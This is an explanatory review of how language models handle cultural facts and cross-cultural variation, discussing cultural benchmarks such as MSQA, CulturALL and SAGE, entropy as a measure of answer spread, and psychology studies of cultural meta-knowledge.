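# Cultural knowledge and meta-cultural competency in language models

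## Knowing an answer and knowing how far answers vary

People around the world ask language models everyday questions, and the right answer often depends on where the person asking lives. Researchers who study how models handle this distinguish two abilities. Cultural knowledge means knowing the right answer for a given culture. Meta-cultural competency means recognising that answers differ across cultures, judging roughly how much they differ, and finding out what one doesn't know about an unfamiliar culture. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, argued that a model needs meta-cultural competency as well as facts to be useful in cultures it hasn't encountered.

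Take three ordinary questions. How many days does a week have? Which days are the weekend? What do people eat for breakfast?

A week has seven days everywhere today, so a chatbot that answers "seven" without asking where the user lives won't mislead anyone. But ancient Rome kept an eight-day market cycle, revolutionary France decreed ten-day weeks, and the Soviet Union tried five-day and six-day weeks between 1929 and 1940.

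Weekend days vary between countries, but within a country they are usually the same for nearly everyone with an office job, because law or government practice sets them. The weekend is Saturday and Sunday in most countries, and Friday and Saturday in Israel and some seventeen Muslim-majority countries, including Egypt and Saudi Arabia. In Brunei, people have Friday and Sunday off and work on Saturday.

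The weekend is usually, but not always, the same throughout a country. Since 1 January 2022, federal employees in the United Arab Emirates have worked a half-day on Friday and had Saturday and Sunday off, but the government of Sharjah, one of the seven emirates, gives its staff all of Friday off as well, according to the UAE government (2026). In Malaysia, the weekend varies by state. Johor moved to a Saturday–Sunday weekend in January 2025, while Kedah, Kelantan and Terengganu kept Friday and Saturday, as the national news agency Bernama reported when Johor announced the change. That difference still held in October 2026, when education officials told schools in the three states to open as normal on a Sunday, according to The Star's *Schools in Kedah, Kelantan and Terengganu to operate as usual* (2026).

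The answer can also change suddenly. Nepalis had only Saturday off until April 2026, when the cabinet added Sunday in response to rising fuel prices. In June the government denied that it was about to cancel the Sunday holiday, as Ekantipur's *आइतबारको बिदा खारेज गर्न लागिएको होइन* (2026) reported. By late October the longer weekend was benefiting hotels, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Two-day weekend boosts tourism across hill stations* (2026). A model whose training text stops in 2025 will still answer "Saturday", which was correct at the time.

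Breakfast varies both between and within countries. *Breakfast Characteristics and Their Association with Energy, Macronutrients, and Food Intake*, a review of 38 studies of children and adolescents, found that the main components were ready-to-eat cereal, milk and bread in most European and North American studies, tortillas and beans among Mexican children, and rice or bread with side dishes in Japan. *Nutrient Intake, Diet Quality, and Weight Measures in Breakfast Patterns* sorted 14,220 American children into twelve patterns, using survey data from 2001 to 2008. The most common pattern, a mix of grains, milk, sweets and fruit juice, covered only 21.8% of them, and 18.7% ate no breakfast at all. *Breakfast in Human Nutrition* describes a study of 529 children in the French city of Rennes, where 40% ate a sweet breakfast, 27% a traditional French one and 18% cereal with milk. *Status and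 Associated Factors of Breakfast Consumption Among Chinese Residents*, a national survey, found that rice, wheat or corn was the most common choice, at 70.5%, and that 41% of people did not eat breakfast every day.

### Facts, and the spread of facts

Someone who can say that Egypt's weekend is Friday and Saturday has cultural knowledge. Psychologists call this primary knowledge and distinguish it from meta-knowledge, an accurate sense of how many people in a culture know or prefer something. Variational awareness, the part of meta-cultural competency that lies in the model itself, means representing the possible answers to a question and roughly how they are spread across cultures. Saha and colleagues ask for reasonable estimates, not exact ones. For weekends, a model might only need to represent that Saturday–Sunday is most common, a sizeable minority of places use Friday–Saturday, and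 a few do something else. The rest of meta-cultural competency, called explication and negotiation, means saying what one assumes or does not know about the other person's culture and asking in order to learn it. It shows only in conversation.

Variation comes in two kinds. Between-culture variation is how much the typical answer differs from one culture to another. It has a size and a pattern, meaning which cultures give which answer, and a model can get either right while missing the other. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) measures the two separately. Within-culture variation is how much people inside one culture differ among themselves. The length of the week doesn't vary in either way, weekends vary mostly between cultures, and breakfast varies a lot both between and within them.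 Answers to some questions could also vary only within cultures. If half the people in every country showered in the morning and half in the evening, knowing someone's country would not help a model predict when they shower.

Facts are harder to separate from variation for breakfast than for weekends. The weekend in Egypt is Friday and Saturday. In Rennes, 40% of the children eat a sweet breakfast, which is a fact about variation, but a model could have memorised it like any other fact.

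### Four combinations

A model may or may not know the facts, and it may or may not know that they vary between cultures. For each combination, the table gives two invented but plausible replies. One answers a question that names a country. The other answers an unconditioned question, which names no culture even though its answer depends on culture.

| What the model knows | "Which days are the weekend in Egypt?" | "Which days are the weekend?" |
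|---|---|---|
| Facts and variation | Friday and Saturday. | It depends on the country. Saturday and Sunday in most, Friday and Saturday in much of the Middle East. Where are you? |
| Facts, not variation | Friday and Saturday. | Saturday and Sunday. |
| Variation, not facts | I'm not sure about Egypt. Some countries take Friday and Saturday, others Saturday and Sunday, so check before you travel. | It depends on the country, though Saturday and Sunday is the most common. Where are you? |
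| Neither | Saturday and Sunday. | Saturday and Sunday. |

A model can give Egypt's weekend correctly when asked about Egypt, yet answer as if every country had the same weekend when the question names no country. One plausible explanation is that the word "Egypt" prompts the Egyptian answer, while a question without a country prompts the most frequent answer in the training text. People do something similar when they tell a foreign colleague "let's talk after the weekend" and only later remember that the colleague works on Sundays.

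A model that knows how far answers vary but not the answers themselves does worse on a quiz but is arguably safer to use. It won't give the traveller a wrong date, and it leaves room for correction.

The replies are imperfect evidence, since a model might say "it depends on the country" out of habit about anything that sounds cultural. Asking about the length of the week is a useful check because "it depends" is wrong there, and a model that is aware of variation must also know where there is none.

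### What a model's probabilities are, and how to measure their spread

A written reply also leaves out most of what a model computes. Models build text out of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The program then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and repeats the process for the next token.

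Researchers can use this to find the model's probability distribution over a set of answers. They ask a question with a short list of possible answers, read off the scores of the tokens that stand for those answers, and apply the softmax to those scores alone. Suppose that for "Which days are the weekend?" a model gives a score of 3 to Saturday–Sunday, 1 to Friday–Saturday and 0 to Friday only. The softmax makes these about 84%, 11% and 4%. A user who always gets the most probable answer would see only "Saturday and Sunday", not the probability the model gave to the other answers.

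Entropy condenses such a distribution into one number, which says how spread out the probabilities are. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then the entropy H is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, and an answer with probability zero adds nothing. The unit is the bit. A fair coin lands heads with probability ½ and tails with probability ½, and log₂ ½ is −1, so its entropy is −(½ × −1 + ½ × −1) = 1 bit. A coin with heads on both sides lands heads with probability 1, and log₂ 1 is 0, so its entropy is 0 bits. Nobody learns anything from watching it land. With more than two options entropy can exceed 1 bit, up to a maximum of log₂ of the number of options, which it reaches when all of them are equally likely.

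The invented weekend distribution has an entropy of about 0.76 bits, out of a maximum of 1.58 for three options. If the question named Egypt and the model then put 98% on Friday–Saturday and 1% on each of the others, the entropy would fall to about 0.16 bits. Naming a country should reduce the entropy less for breakfast. The shares of the twelve American patterns have an entropy of about 3.2 bits, close to the maximum of 3.6, so a model should not be nearly certain what an American child eats in the morning, even if it picks the most common pattern.

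Entropy depends on how finely the answers are divided. Grouping the same American children only by whether they ate breakfast reduces it from 3.2 bits to 0.7. High entropy in a model can also have more than one cause. A model may split its probability between two definitions of the weekend because it has learned that countries differ or because it lacks the relevant information, and the entropy is the same either way.

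### Benchmarks, and the country as a stand-in for culture

Most cultural testing of models relies instead on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers use to score a model on one or more cultures. A question usually names a country and has one accepted answer, and the score is the share of questions the model gets right. A benchmark would cover the kind of facts in the Egypt column of the table above. On those facts, a model that also has a sense of how answers vary scores the same as one that knows only the facts, and a model that admits it is unsure gets no more credit than one that confidently gives the wrong days. Saha and colleagues object that a high score shows knowledge of the cultures on the test but is little evidence of how the model would manage in a new one.

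Benchmarks usually treat a country as a culture because surveys and statistics come by country and a country's name fits easily into a question. Saha and colleagues, building on an earlier survey of the field, describe culture more loosely, as a combination of two sets of attributes. One set identifies a group of people, by region, religion, ethnicity or age, for instance, and the other identifies a domain of life, such as food. Any combination counts, so dog lovers in Albuquerque are a culture just as Indonesian men are. By this description, there are far too many small cultures for any benchmark to list, and nearly everyone belongs to some of them.

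Country is a rough but somewhat useful proxy for culture. It predicts the weekend well in Egypt, less well in Malaysia, where the weekend depends on the state, and even less well in the Emirates, where it depends on the employer. Grouping people by country can also separate those who share an answer, such as office workers in Cairo and Amman, who have the same days off. For breakfast, it hides most of the variation. A benchmark that accepts only one answer per country ignores variation within a culture, so a model that correctly answers "it varies from household to household" may lose marks.

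### The open question

Is tracking variation a competence of its own, or does it follow from knowing enough facts?

There is a simple argument that knowing enough facts is all it takes to know how far answers vary. Anyone with a complete and current list of every country's weekend can count the entries and see how much they differ. On this view, a model that seems unaware of variation only lacks facts, and developers who keep adding knowledge will fix the problem without aiming at it.

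However, the argument holds only if the list is complete and the model counts the different answers on it. Learning to predict the next word doesn't guarantee that a model will use what it knows about Egypt, Brunei and Nepal when a question mentions none of them. The list is also never complete, because there is a long tail of cultures and some governments change the weekend at short notice. It also seems possible to be aware that answers vary without having the list. A person who has lived in three countries will probably expect a fourth to have its own breakfast habits before knowing any of them.

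If awareness of variation comes from knowing facts, a model's score on factual questions should be enough to predict how well it judges how far answers vary. If it is a separate competence, two models that know equally many facts might differ in how well they judge variation, or one model might judge it well for cultures whose facts it gets wrong. A correlation between factual knowledge and awareness of variation would not be enough to decide between these explanations, because a generally more capable model might be better at both for unrelated reasons.

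## Benchmarks that test cultural facts

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests cultural knowledge with 1,064 questions in eleven languages, including English, Chinese, Thai and Malay. Native speakers took each fact from local sources, such as encyclopedias, government websites and folklore sites, and wrote the question in the original language rather than translating it from English.

One of the English questions is which term people use instead of "Māori English", given that non-Māori people can speak it too. The accepted answer is "Aotearoa English", after the Māori name for New Zealand. One of the Russian questions is where and when the first congress of Tver zemstvo doctors opened. (A zemstvo was an elected local council in the Russian Empire.) The answer is Tver, on 7 June 1871.

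Every question must have exactly one short answer, and that answer must not change over time. These rules make answers easy to check, but they also exclude many things that vary within a country or over time. A question about what people eat for breakfast breaks the first rule because people in the same country eat different things. A question about which days are the weekend in Nepal breaks the second because the answer has changed.

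### How MSQA scores an answer

Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marks the answers. Suppose the question is when a festival takes place and the accepted answer is "May". The judge marks a reply that puts the festival in May as correct, whatever else it adds, and marks "June" as wrong. It records a reply that only describes the dances as a non-answer, along with refusals and admissions of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues had people check 600 of the judge's decisions, and the checkers agreed with 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also one of the models under test, but it was about as accurate when marking its own answers as when marking those of two competitors.

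The main score, F, combines two percentages. C is the share of all questions that the model gets right, and A is the share it gets right among those it tries to answer. F is their harmonic mean:

F = 2CA / (C + A)

Chen and colleagues tested 21 models, five times each. These are the results for four of them, in percent:

| Model | Right | No answer | Wrong | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 68.7 |
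| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 52.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 49.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, and GPT-5.5 came second. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked seventh, but it gave wrong answers half as often as GPT-5.5 because it declined to answer more than a third of the questions. If it had guessed wrongly on those questions, its F would have fallen to 39.5, so MSQA gives some credit for declining to answer. People who need to avoid wrong answers, such as someone planning a funeral abroad, might still prefer Claude Opus 4.7 to GPT-5.5.

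Most models are bad at judging when their answers are likely to be wrong. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When most models reported a confidence above 90, they were right only 20% to 50% of the time. This matters for meta-cultural competency because a model that doesn't detect a gap in its knowledge has no reason to ask about it. The problem may not be specific to culture, though, since the same models might be just as overconfident about obscure chemistry.

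### CulturALL: facts inside a situation

The questions in *CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) are closer to what people ask a chatbot. The benchmark has 2,610 items in 14 languages, covering 51 countries and regions. Each item describes a situation and asks a question about it that has a short, objective answer.

In one example, a user asks in Chinese for advice about flowers in late August. The model has to work out which festival falls then, recall its customs and the meanings of different flowers, and use these to give a suitable reply. Other topics include how floors are numbered, which colour marks a rising share price and which number to call when lost in the mountains.

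The writers left out explicit hints about the culture because real users seldom mention where they are from. The model has to infer the culture from the language, vocabulary and local references. Many of these questions therefore resemble unconditioned questions, but they still have a single accepted answer. A model that answered a question in Spanish with "it depends on the country" could lose the point, even though Spanish is an official language in some twenty countries.

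GPT-4o judges each answer as right or wrong, with no category for admitting uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search scored highest, at 44.48%. Without search it scored 37.89%, about the same as GPT-5 (37.59%) and Claude Opus 4 (36.70%). These models all date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

The low scores partly reflect how Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They first tried each draft on three older models, and if two or more answered correctly, a person tried to make the question harder, for example by replacing a familiar place, such as Hong Kong, with a more obscure one, such as the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there. They also removed every item that all 15 tested set-ups answered correctly. A score of 44% therefore doesn't mean that the model fails at most everyday tasks that involve culture. The same model's 18.47% on the hard items means even less on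 its own, because an item counts as hard only if at most four of the 15 set-ups got it right.

When Lin and colleagues translated the questions into English, the best model's score fell from 44.48% to 36.40%. They suggest that translation loses cultural nuance. It may also remove the best clue to which country a question is about, so the model gives another country's answer. A similar check on MSQA supports the second explanation, because translating its questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5. A question about doctors in Tver is still clearly about Russia in English, while a question about flowers in August could be about anywhere.

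### What a high score means

A high score on MSQA is good evidence that a model knows many obscure facts about the places where people speak the eleven languages. It doesn't estimate the share of all such facts that the model knows, because the writers favoured difficult questions. It also doesn't cover speakers of Arabic, Hindi, Swahili or Turkish. The margin of error on a score is about 2.5 points, so GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Seed 2.1 Pro, which scored between 50.4 and 50.9, are effectively tied.

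Comparing scores across languages is riskier still. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.0 in Thai and 52.8 in Japanese, but the Thai questions are easier on the whole, and the Japanese ones include more about history and belief systems. The gap therefore doesn't show that the model has more knowledge of Thailand than of Japan. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that equal scores on two local tests do not mean equal performance unless the questions are matched for difficulty.

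Chen and colleagues call local knowledge a "necessary but not sufficient" condition for a model to be culturally aligned, meaning that it acts appropriately in a given culture. They argue that a model can't reliably interpret a local reference without knowing the relevant fact, though it may know the fact and still apply it badly.

The second half of that claim is more debatable. A model that doesn't know the local custom but suspects there is one could look it up or ask the user. Chen and colleagues tested lookup by giving some models web search results before they answered. GPT-5.2 and a small model from ByteDance's Doubao family gained 4 to 5 points, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. Search engines index many local sources poorly, and models sometimes misread what they find. Chen and colleagues did not test asking the user, who may well know the answer or be able to ask someone who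 does.

### Comparing two named cultures

Researchers can ask how two cultures differ, rather than asking about one culture at a time. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this with SAGE, a benchmark built around 210 concepts in Chinese and Spanish. Some concepts have a clear counterpart in the other language. Others match only partly, such as the Chinese *guójiā*, which can correspond to *nación* (nation) or *estado* (state). A few have no counterpart, such as *yuán*, a fated tie between people, which is not quite the Spanish *destino*.

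Guo and colleagues placed these concepts in 15 kinds of scenario. In one, people swap stories about the Mid-Autumn Festival and the Day of the Dead. In another, people hear the same poem and disagree about what a butterfly stands for. The question doesn't name the concept, so the model has to recognise it. Of the 4,530 items, about 62% are multiple choice, 20% are true or false, and the rest are short-answer questions, which experts mark.

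Most of the multiple-choice and true-or-false items include wrong options based on common misunderstandings. Examples are assuming that a symbol means the same thing to everyone, equating a foreign custom with one at home, and judging a foreign custom by how people at home would feel about it.

The best proprietary models in the test were GPT-4o, which scored 0.41 out of 1 in Chinese and 0.40 in Spanish, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 0.38 and 0.39. Both are now very old. A small Llama model had the lowest scores, 0.04 and 0.03, which are hard to take as a measure of cultural understanding because random guesses on the true-or-false items alone would earn about 0.10. The model probably often failed to give a usable answer, which Guo and colleagues count as wrong.

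Guo and colleagues then repeated the test with explanations added to the prompt. GPT-4o's score in Chinese rose from 0.41 to 0.85 with a one-sentence definition of the concept, and to 0.91 with a detailed explanation of how the two cultures differ. They conclude that models often have the knowledge but fail to apply it unless the prompt points them to it. However, a definition would also help a model that never had the knowledge, so the experiment can't distinguish the two cases.

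A different kind of hint might show whether the model lacks the relevant facts or fails to consider cultural differences. Researchers could tell the model that Chinese and Spanish speakers may understand the symbol differently, without saying how. If the score rose sharply, the model must have had the facts but not considered that the two groups might differ. If the score hardly moved, the model probably lacked the facts. Guo and colleagues' three levels of help do not include this hint.

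SAGE mostly tests knowledge of cultural facts. A scenario in which a Chinese and a Spanish speaker misunderstand each other suggests that their cultures differ, so the model doesn't have to infer this. It only has to state how they differ, which it could have memorised. Comparing two cultures also doesn't show how common either view is in the rest of the world. For example, someone can know that Egypt and France have different weekends without knowing which country's is more common.

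The options that treat a symbol as universal come closest to testing variational awareness, because a model that assumes everyone agrees on the symbol's meaning will tend to choose them. But a model could also avoid them by always choosing the politest option. Guo and colleagues' templates for low-risk replies include asking what the symbol means in the other person's culture. Asking this is good behaviour in a conversation, but choosing it in a multiple-choice test may let a model score well without knowing anything about either culture.

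### The objection from anthropology

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, object to the idea of culture behind many of these tests. They examined 20 benchmarks, which they picked by hand, and found four ways of framing culture:

- **Knowledge:** facts, traditions and symbols, such as foods and holidays.
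- **Preference:** shared moral, social or political attitudes, which researchers usually measure with surveys.
- **Dynamics:** what people do and mean in a particular situation, for example in a conversation or a story.
- **Bias:** stereotypes and discrimination in what a model writes.

Most of the prominent benchmarks use one of the first two framings. AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that these benchmarks treat culture as a static set of facts, or of attitudes that a survey can measure. Anthropologists tend to see culture as something people act out, argue about and change.

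The paper lists six recurring flaws. Almost all the benchmarks draw on sources such as Reddit, X and Wikipedia, whose users are mostly Western, male and urban. Some equate countries with cultures, or treat a few annotators as representative of a whole group. Others reduce moral judgement to survey scales, remove context from situations, or assume that people within a culture agree.

The last of these flaws, discarding disagreement, matters most for measuring variation. Social Chemistry 101, a collection of everyday social norms drawn from Reddit, includes explanations that show people reasoning in different ways, but it trains models on the most common answers. Testing whether a model can tell how much people in one culture disagree requires the minority answers too. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks record such disagreements instead of treating them as noise.

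This criticism fits MSQA well, since its rules require answers that never change. That requirement is harmless for the date of a congress in 1871, but it becomes a problem if people take the score as a measure of how well a model understands Russian culture today. However, *Hire Your Anthropologist!* is a position paper and doesn't show by experiment that models with high scores on static facts do badly in real conversations. A benchmark of culture in action also might not measure variational awareness, because a model could handle a dinner party in Cairo well without knowing how dinner parties in Lima differ.

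### Two attempts to name the abilities

Researchers also use words such as "awareness" and "competence" inconsistently, which makes it hard to tell what a benchmark measures. In *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation*, Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of cultural capability, based on research into how people communicate across cultures. Cultural awareness is accurate knowledge, cultural sensitivity is presenting that knowledge respectfully, and cultural competence is adapting as a conversation goes on.

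Suppose a pupil asks why some communities prefer spiritual healing to clinical treatment. An aware model describes the practices correctly, and a sensitive one does so without moralising. If the pupil then mentions that people at home rely on herbal remedies, a competent model takes this into account in its next reply.

"Cultural awareness" in this sense is what this report calls cultural knowledge, not variational awareness. Nejadgholi and colleagues place GeoMLAMA, a test of everyday facts that differ between countries, at this level. Variational awareness has no level of its own. A model's estimate of how answers vary across cultures would count as knowledge, while a reply that acknowledges the variation, instead of implying that people everywhere are basically the same, would show sensitivity. They define all three levels by what a model writes, so a model that represented the variation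 internally but never mentioned it would get no credit for it. They do say that the relevant ability to work out which norms may be specific to a culture and find the missing information before answering is understudied.

*A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google Research, 2026) divides cultural intelligence differently. The first ability, cultural sensing, is detecting whether culture matters to a question. The second, scoping, is working out which culture the question is about, or recognising that this is unclear. The third, fluency, covers accurate facts, a fair picture of diversity and a suitable tone.

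Variational awareness is spread over all three. It overlaps only partly with sensing. Dev and colleagues count a question about the postures in Bharatanatyam, an Indian classical dance, as cultural, even though dancers everywhere use the same postures and the answer therefore doesn't vary. Scoping is closer to variational awareness. One of their sample questions is whether it is polite to finish all the food on your plate, and the model should recognise that this has no single answer worldwide.

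Two measures of diversity come closest, and they roughly match variation between cultures and variation within a culture. For the first, researchers would ask a model for the most popular musicians of all time and check whether the list is mostly Western. For the second, they would ask for a typical breakfast in India and check whether the answer distinguishes the north, where people eat parathas, from the south, where they eat idli and dosa. Both measures reward variety, but neither tests whether the model has the proportions right. A model could name one musician from each continent without being able to estimate how many people listen to any of them.

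The table shows where each ability would fall in the two schemes.

| Ability | Awareness, sensitivity, competence | Cultural intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the answer for a named culture | Awareness | Fluency (accuracy) |
| Recognising that answers differ | Sensitivity, if the reply shows it | Sensing and scoping |
| Judging how much they differ | Awareness, as a further fact | Fluency (diversity), in part |
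| Asking about the user's culture | Competence | Scoping, and fluency in how the model asks |

Neither paper includes test results for models, so we don't yet know whether models in practice have some of these abilities without the others. If models that do well on one nearly always do well on the others, the distinctions may matter less than you would expect from the terminology.

### The case for testing facts

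A practical advantage of fact tests is that anyone can check the answers. Judging whether a reply is respectful or fits the situation usually takes human raters, and Dev and colleagues warn that raters who are too alike may reward a model simply for meeting the expectations of the dominant culture. Fact tests can also contain errors, but a critic can point to the faulty question and cite a source.

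Benchmarks of cultural facts also catch errors that matter. Chen and colleagues describe several hypothetical cases. A Japanese shopping assistant recommends a condolence envelope with a knot that people use for occasions they expect to recur. A Russian gift assistant suggests twelve roses for a birthday, although even numbers of flowers are associated with funerals. A Chinese marketing assistant writes "Happy Qingming Festival" for a day when families remember their dead. This type of error is common. In 47.3% of the wrong answers on MSQA, the models confused one custom, belief or symbol with another.

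Knowing that customs vary would not by itself have prevented these errors. It might have led the gift assistant to check whether the number of roses matters in Russia, but it would still have needed to find the answer. Saha and colleagues object that no set of fact tests can cover every culture. That is a good reason not to rely on these tests alone, but it is still worth testing models on the customs of the countries where companies already sell them.

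Researchers who study cultural variation also need facts about individual cultures. For example, to check a model's claim that a sizeable minority of countries have a Friday–Saturday weekend, they first need to know which days make up the weekend in each country.

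## Landmarks and persuasion: estimating what people elsewhere know and prefer

Psychologists studied primary knowledge and meta-knowledge in people years before chatbots became common. *Meta-knowledge of Culture Promotes Cultural Competence* (Leung, Lee and Chiu, 2013) gives "Culture X is individualist" as an example of primary knowledge. Knowing what share of Culture X's members would recognise a certain building is meta-knowledge.

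Researchers usually measure primary knowledge by asking people to rate themselves on statements like "I know the marriage systems of other cultures". Alternatively, they describe a misunderstanding between people from two cultures and ask which cultural difference it would help to know about to resolve it. To measure meta-knowledge, Leung and colleagues ask what percentage of people in a culture know something. People who overrate themselves can score well on a self-rating, but researchers can check an estimated percentage against the real one.

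Meta-knowledge matters in conversation because speakers leave out what they think the listener already knows. In an earlier experiment that Leung and colleagues cite, one group of students estimated how many fellow students knew certain public figures, and another group described the same figures. The second group gave shorter descriptions of the figures that the first group thought were widely known. Mainland Chinese students in Hong Kong also got on better with local students if they judged more accurately how popular different values were there, though this correlation doesn't show which caused which.

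### Describing landmarks to two audiences

Leung and colleagues tested whether people make the same adjustment for listeners from another culture. They showed 40 Chinese students in Hong Kong photos of 17 landmarks and asked them to describe 14 of them. The other three were distractors. Some of the 14, like the Statue of Liberty, were familiar in both Hong Kong and New York. Others, like the Guggenheim Museum, were more familiar in one city than the other, and some, like Kowloon City Park, were obscure in both.

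The students first tried to name each landmark. They then estimated what percentage of students at their own university, and at a university in New York, could name it. Finally, they described the 14 landmarks aloud for either a Hong Kong or a New York audience, and the researchers counted the words.

The average description was about 72 words long. Descriptions for a Hong Kong audience were 0.18 words shorter for each percentage point increase in the estimated share of Hong Kong students who knew the landmark. Descriptions for a New York audience were 0.27 words shorter for each point increase in the New York estimate. A 50-point increase therefore corresponded to about 9 fewer words for Hong Kong and 13 or 14 fewer for New York.

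Leung and colleagues also report that the length of the descriptions didn't depend on how well known the landmark was in the other city, but the text seems to contain a mistake. They write twice that descriptions for Hong Kong were unrelated to the New York estimates, first with a coefficient of 0.08 and then with 0.18. The second sentence was probably meant to be about descriptions for New York and the Hong Kong estimates. They call this effect non-significant, but a footnote gives what looks like the same 0.18 with a p-value of .004, which would make it significant.

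The other published numbers mostly support this reading. If the footnote describes the New York audience, adding the reported differences between audiences gives −0.15 and −0.08 for the Hong Kong audience, close to the 0.18-word decrease and the 0.08 in the text. In that case, students gave New Yorkers slightly longer descriptions of landmarks that were better known in Hong Kong, perhaps because they had more to say about local places. The main result still holds, but "unrelated to the other city's knowledge" is probably true for only one of the two audiences.

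The experiment shows that people use their estimates, but it didn't test whether the estimates are accurate, because nobody asked students in New York which landmarks they knew. The participants' own knowledge may also have affected the length of their descriptions, since it takes more words to describe a building you can't name. That alone wouldn't explain why the Hong Kong estimates predicted length for one audience and the New York estimates predicted it for the other.

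### Persuading a friend

In their other study, Leung and colleagues compared people's estimates of promotion focus with real scores. Promotion focus is a tendency to pursue gains and successes, while its counterpart, prevention focus, is a tendency to avoid losses and failures. The real scores came from *Culture as Common Sense* (Zou, Tam and Morris, 2009), in which 120 European American and 85 Chinese students answered a questionnaire with a scale from 1 to 5. Leung and colleagues then asked 48 American and 54 Chinese students at a university in the American Midwest how widely Americans and Chinese people would endorse the statements in that questionnaire.

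| Promotion focus | Americans | Chinese people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scores | 3.81 | 3.42 | +0.39 |
| American students' estimates | 3.48 | 3.60 | −0.12 |
| Chinese students' estimates | 3.52 | 3.22 | +0.30 |

The American students wrongly expected Chinese people to score higher. Leung and colleagues suggest that the Chinese students did better because they had more contact with the other culture, having lived in the United States for over three years on average. However, the American students' larger error was about their own group, whose score they underestimated by 0.33. Contact also didn't prevent every mistake, since both groups thought Chinese people were about 0.7 points more focused on prevention than Americans, when the real scores were almost identical.

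Another 43 American and 44 Chinese students recalled a time when they persuaded an American or a Chinese friend to do something, and wrote down their arguments. Coders counted how many of the first two arguments were about gains. The Chinese students averaged 0.52 such arguments with American friends and 0.24 with Chinese friends. The American students averaged 0.29 with Chinese friends and 0.09 with American friends.

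Both groups seem to have adapted their arguments to what they believed about the other culture, but the evidence is weak. Neither group's difference was statistically significant on its own (p = .16 for both). Only the interaction was significant, meaning that the friend's nationality had a different effect in the two groups. Both groups used more gain arguments with foreign friends, so a simpler explanation may be that people are more upbeat with foreigners, whatever they think foreigners prefer. Different students provided the estimates and the arguments, so nobody can check whether those with the most mistaken estimates chose the least suitable arguments.

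If Leung and colleagues are right, the American students show how taking someone else's perspective can backfire. An American who tried to see things as a Chinese friend does, but wrongly believed that Chinese people care more about gains, would add gain arguments when the real scores suggest using fewer. The message would then be less suitable than one that ignored culture. A chatbot that tailored its replies to a user's nationality could make the same mistake. The study doesn't show how much harm this does, because Leung and colleagues didn't measure how well different arguments worked.

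Even an accurate group average can be wrong about an individual. The real scores varied a lot within each group, with standard deviations of 0.70 and 0.63. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Chinese student would be more promotion-focused than a randomly chosen American student about a third of the time.

### What people think everyone else believes

American students who misjudge other Americans show what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, which means being wrong about what one's own group believes. Zou and colleagues describe how, in the 1960s, white Americans overestimated other white people's support for segregation, especially if they knew only white people. The researchers argue that people tend to talk in terms of ideas they assume everyone shares, which makes traditional views seem more popular than they are.

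Their own data contain a similar gap. The 120 American students had an average promotion score of 3.81 but rated most Americans at only 3.36. Some students may have rated themselves too highly, so the gap may not come entirely from misjudging others.

Zou and colleagues' main claim is that such perceptions affect behaviour separately from people's own beliefs. In one study, 65 American and 64 Hong Kong students saw a picture of a fish swimming in front of other fish, and rated how much its movements were due to an internal cause. The Americans gave higher ratings (3.66 against 3.18 out of 5). The two groups agreed about equally with the theory that people's dispositions determine their behaviour (5.54 and 5.58 out of 9), but the Americans thought the theory was more popular in America than the Hong Kong students thought it was in Hong Kong (6.46 against 5.69).

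This perceived consensus accounted for part of the cultural difference in how students explained the fish's behaviour. When Zou and colleagues controlled for it, the standardised effect of culture fell from 0.23 to 0.18, so most of the difference remained.

A further experiment varied the audience by giving 121 Hong Kong students, who are familiar with both Chinese and American culture, the fish task with a letter from a researcher at either Hong Kong University or Boston University. Students who thought that Americans believe strongly in dispositions gave more internal explanations when the letter came from Boston, but not when it came from Hong Kong. The equivalent link between students' views of Chinese beliefs and their explanations under the Hong Kong letter was weaker than the Boston link and not statistically significant.

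These studies show that people can hold one belief and attribute a different one to their culture. A language model's training text could reflect either one. If people mostly write what they expect their readers to accept, a model may learn the perceived consensus and repeat people's mistakes about what others in their culture believe.

People within a culture also differ in what they think the consensus is. In *Theories of Culture* (1974), the anthropologist Roger Keesing described a person's cultural competence as a "theory of what his fellows know, believe, and mean", and noted that not everyone has exactly the same theory. He concluded that it is no longer easy to call a culture a heritage that a whole society shares. A 1994 article went further and rejected culture as an analytical concept, according to AnthroBase's *Keesing, Roger Martin (1935–1993)*.

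If Keesing was right, knowing a culture requires knowing how much its people disagree as well as what they typically think. Leung and colleagues accept this, and their definition of meta-knowledge includes how much views vary within a culture. But they tested only estimates of what is typical, and left estimates of variation to future research.

### Estimating one culture and comparing many

Estimating how knowledge or preferences are distributed within one culture is a different skill from knowing how these distributions differ across many cultures. Suppose 90% of people in one city know a landmark, compared with 50% in a second city and 10% in a third. Someone who guesses 70%, 30% and 0% is far off for the first two cities but has a good idea of how much the cities differ. Someone who guesses 50% for all three is exactly right about the second city but misses the variation entirely.

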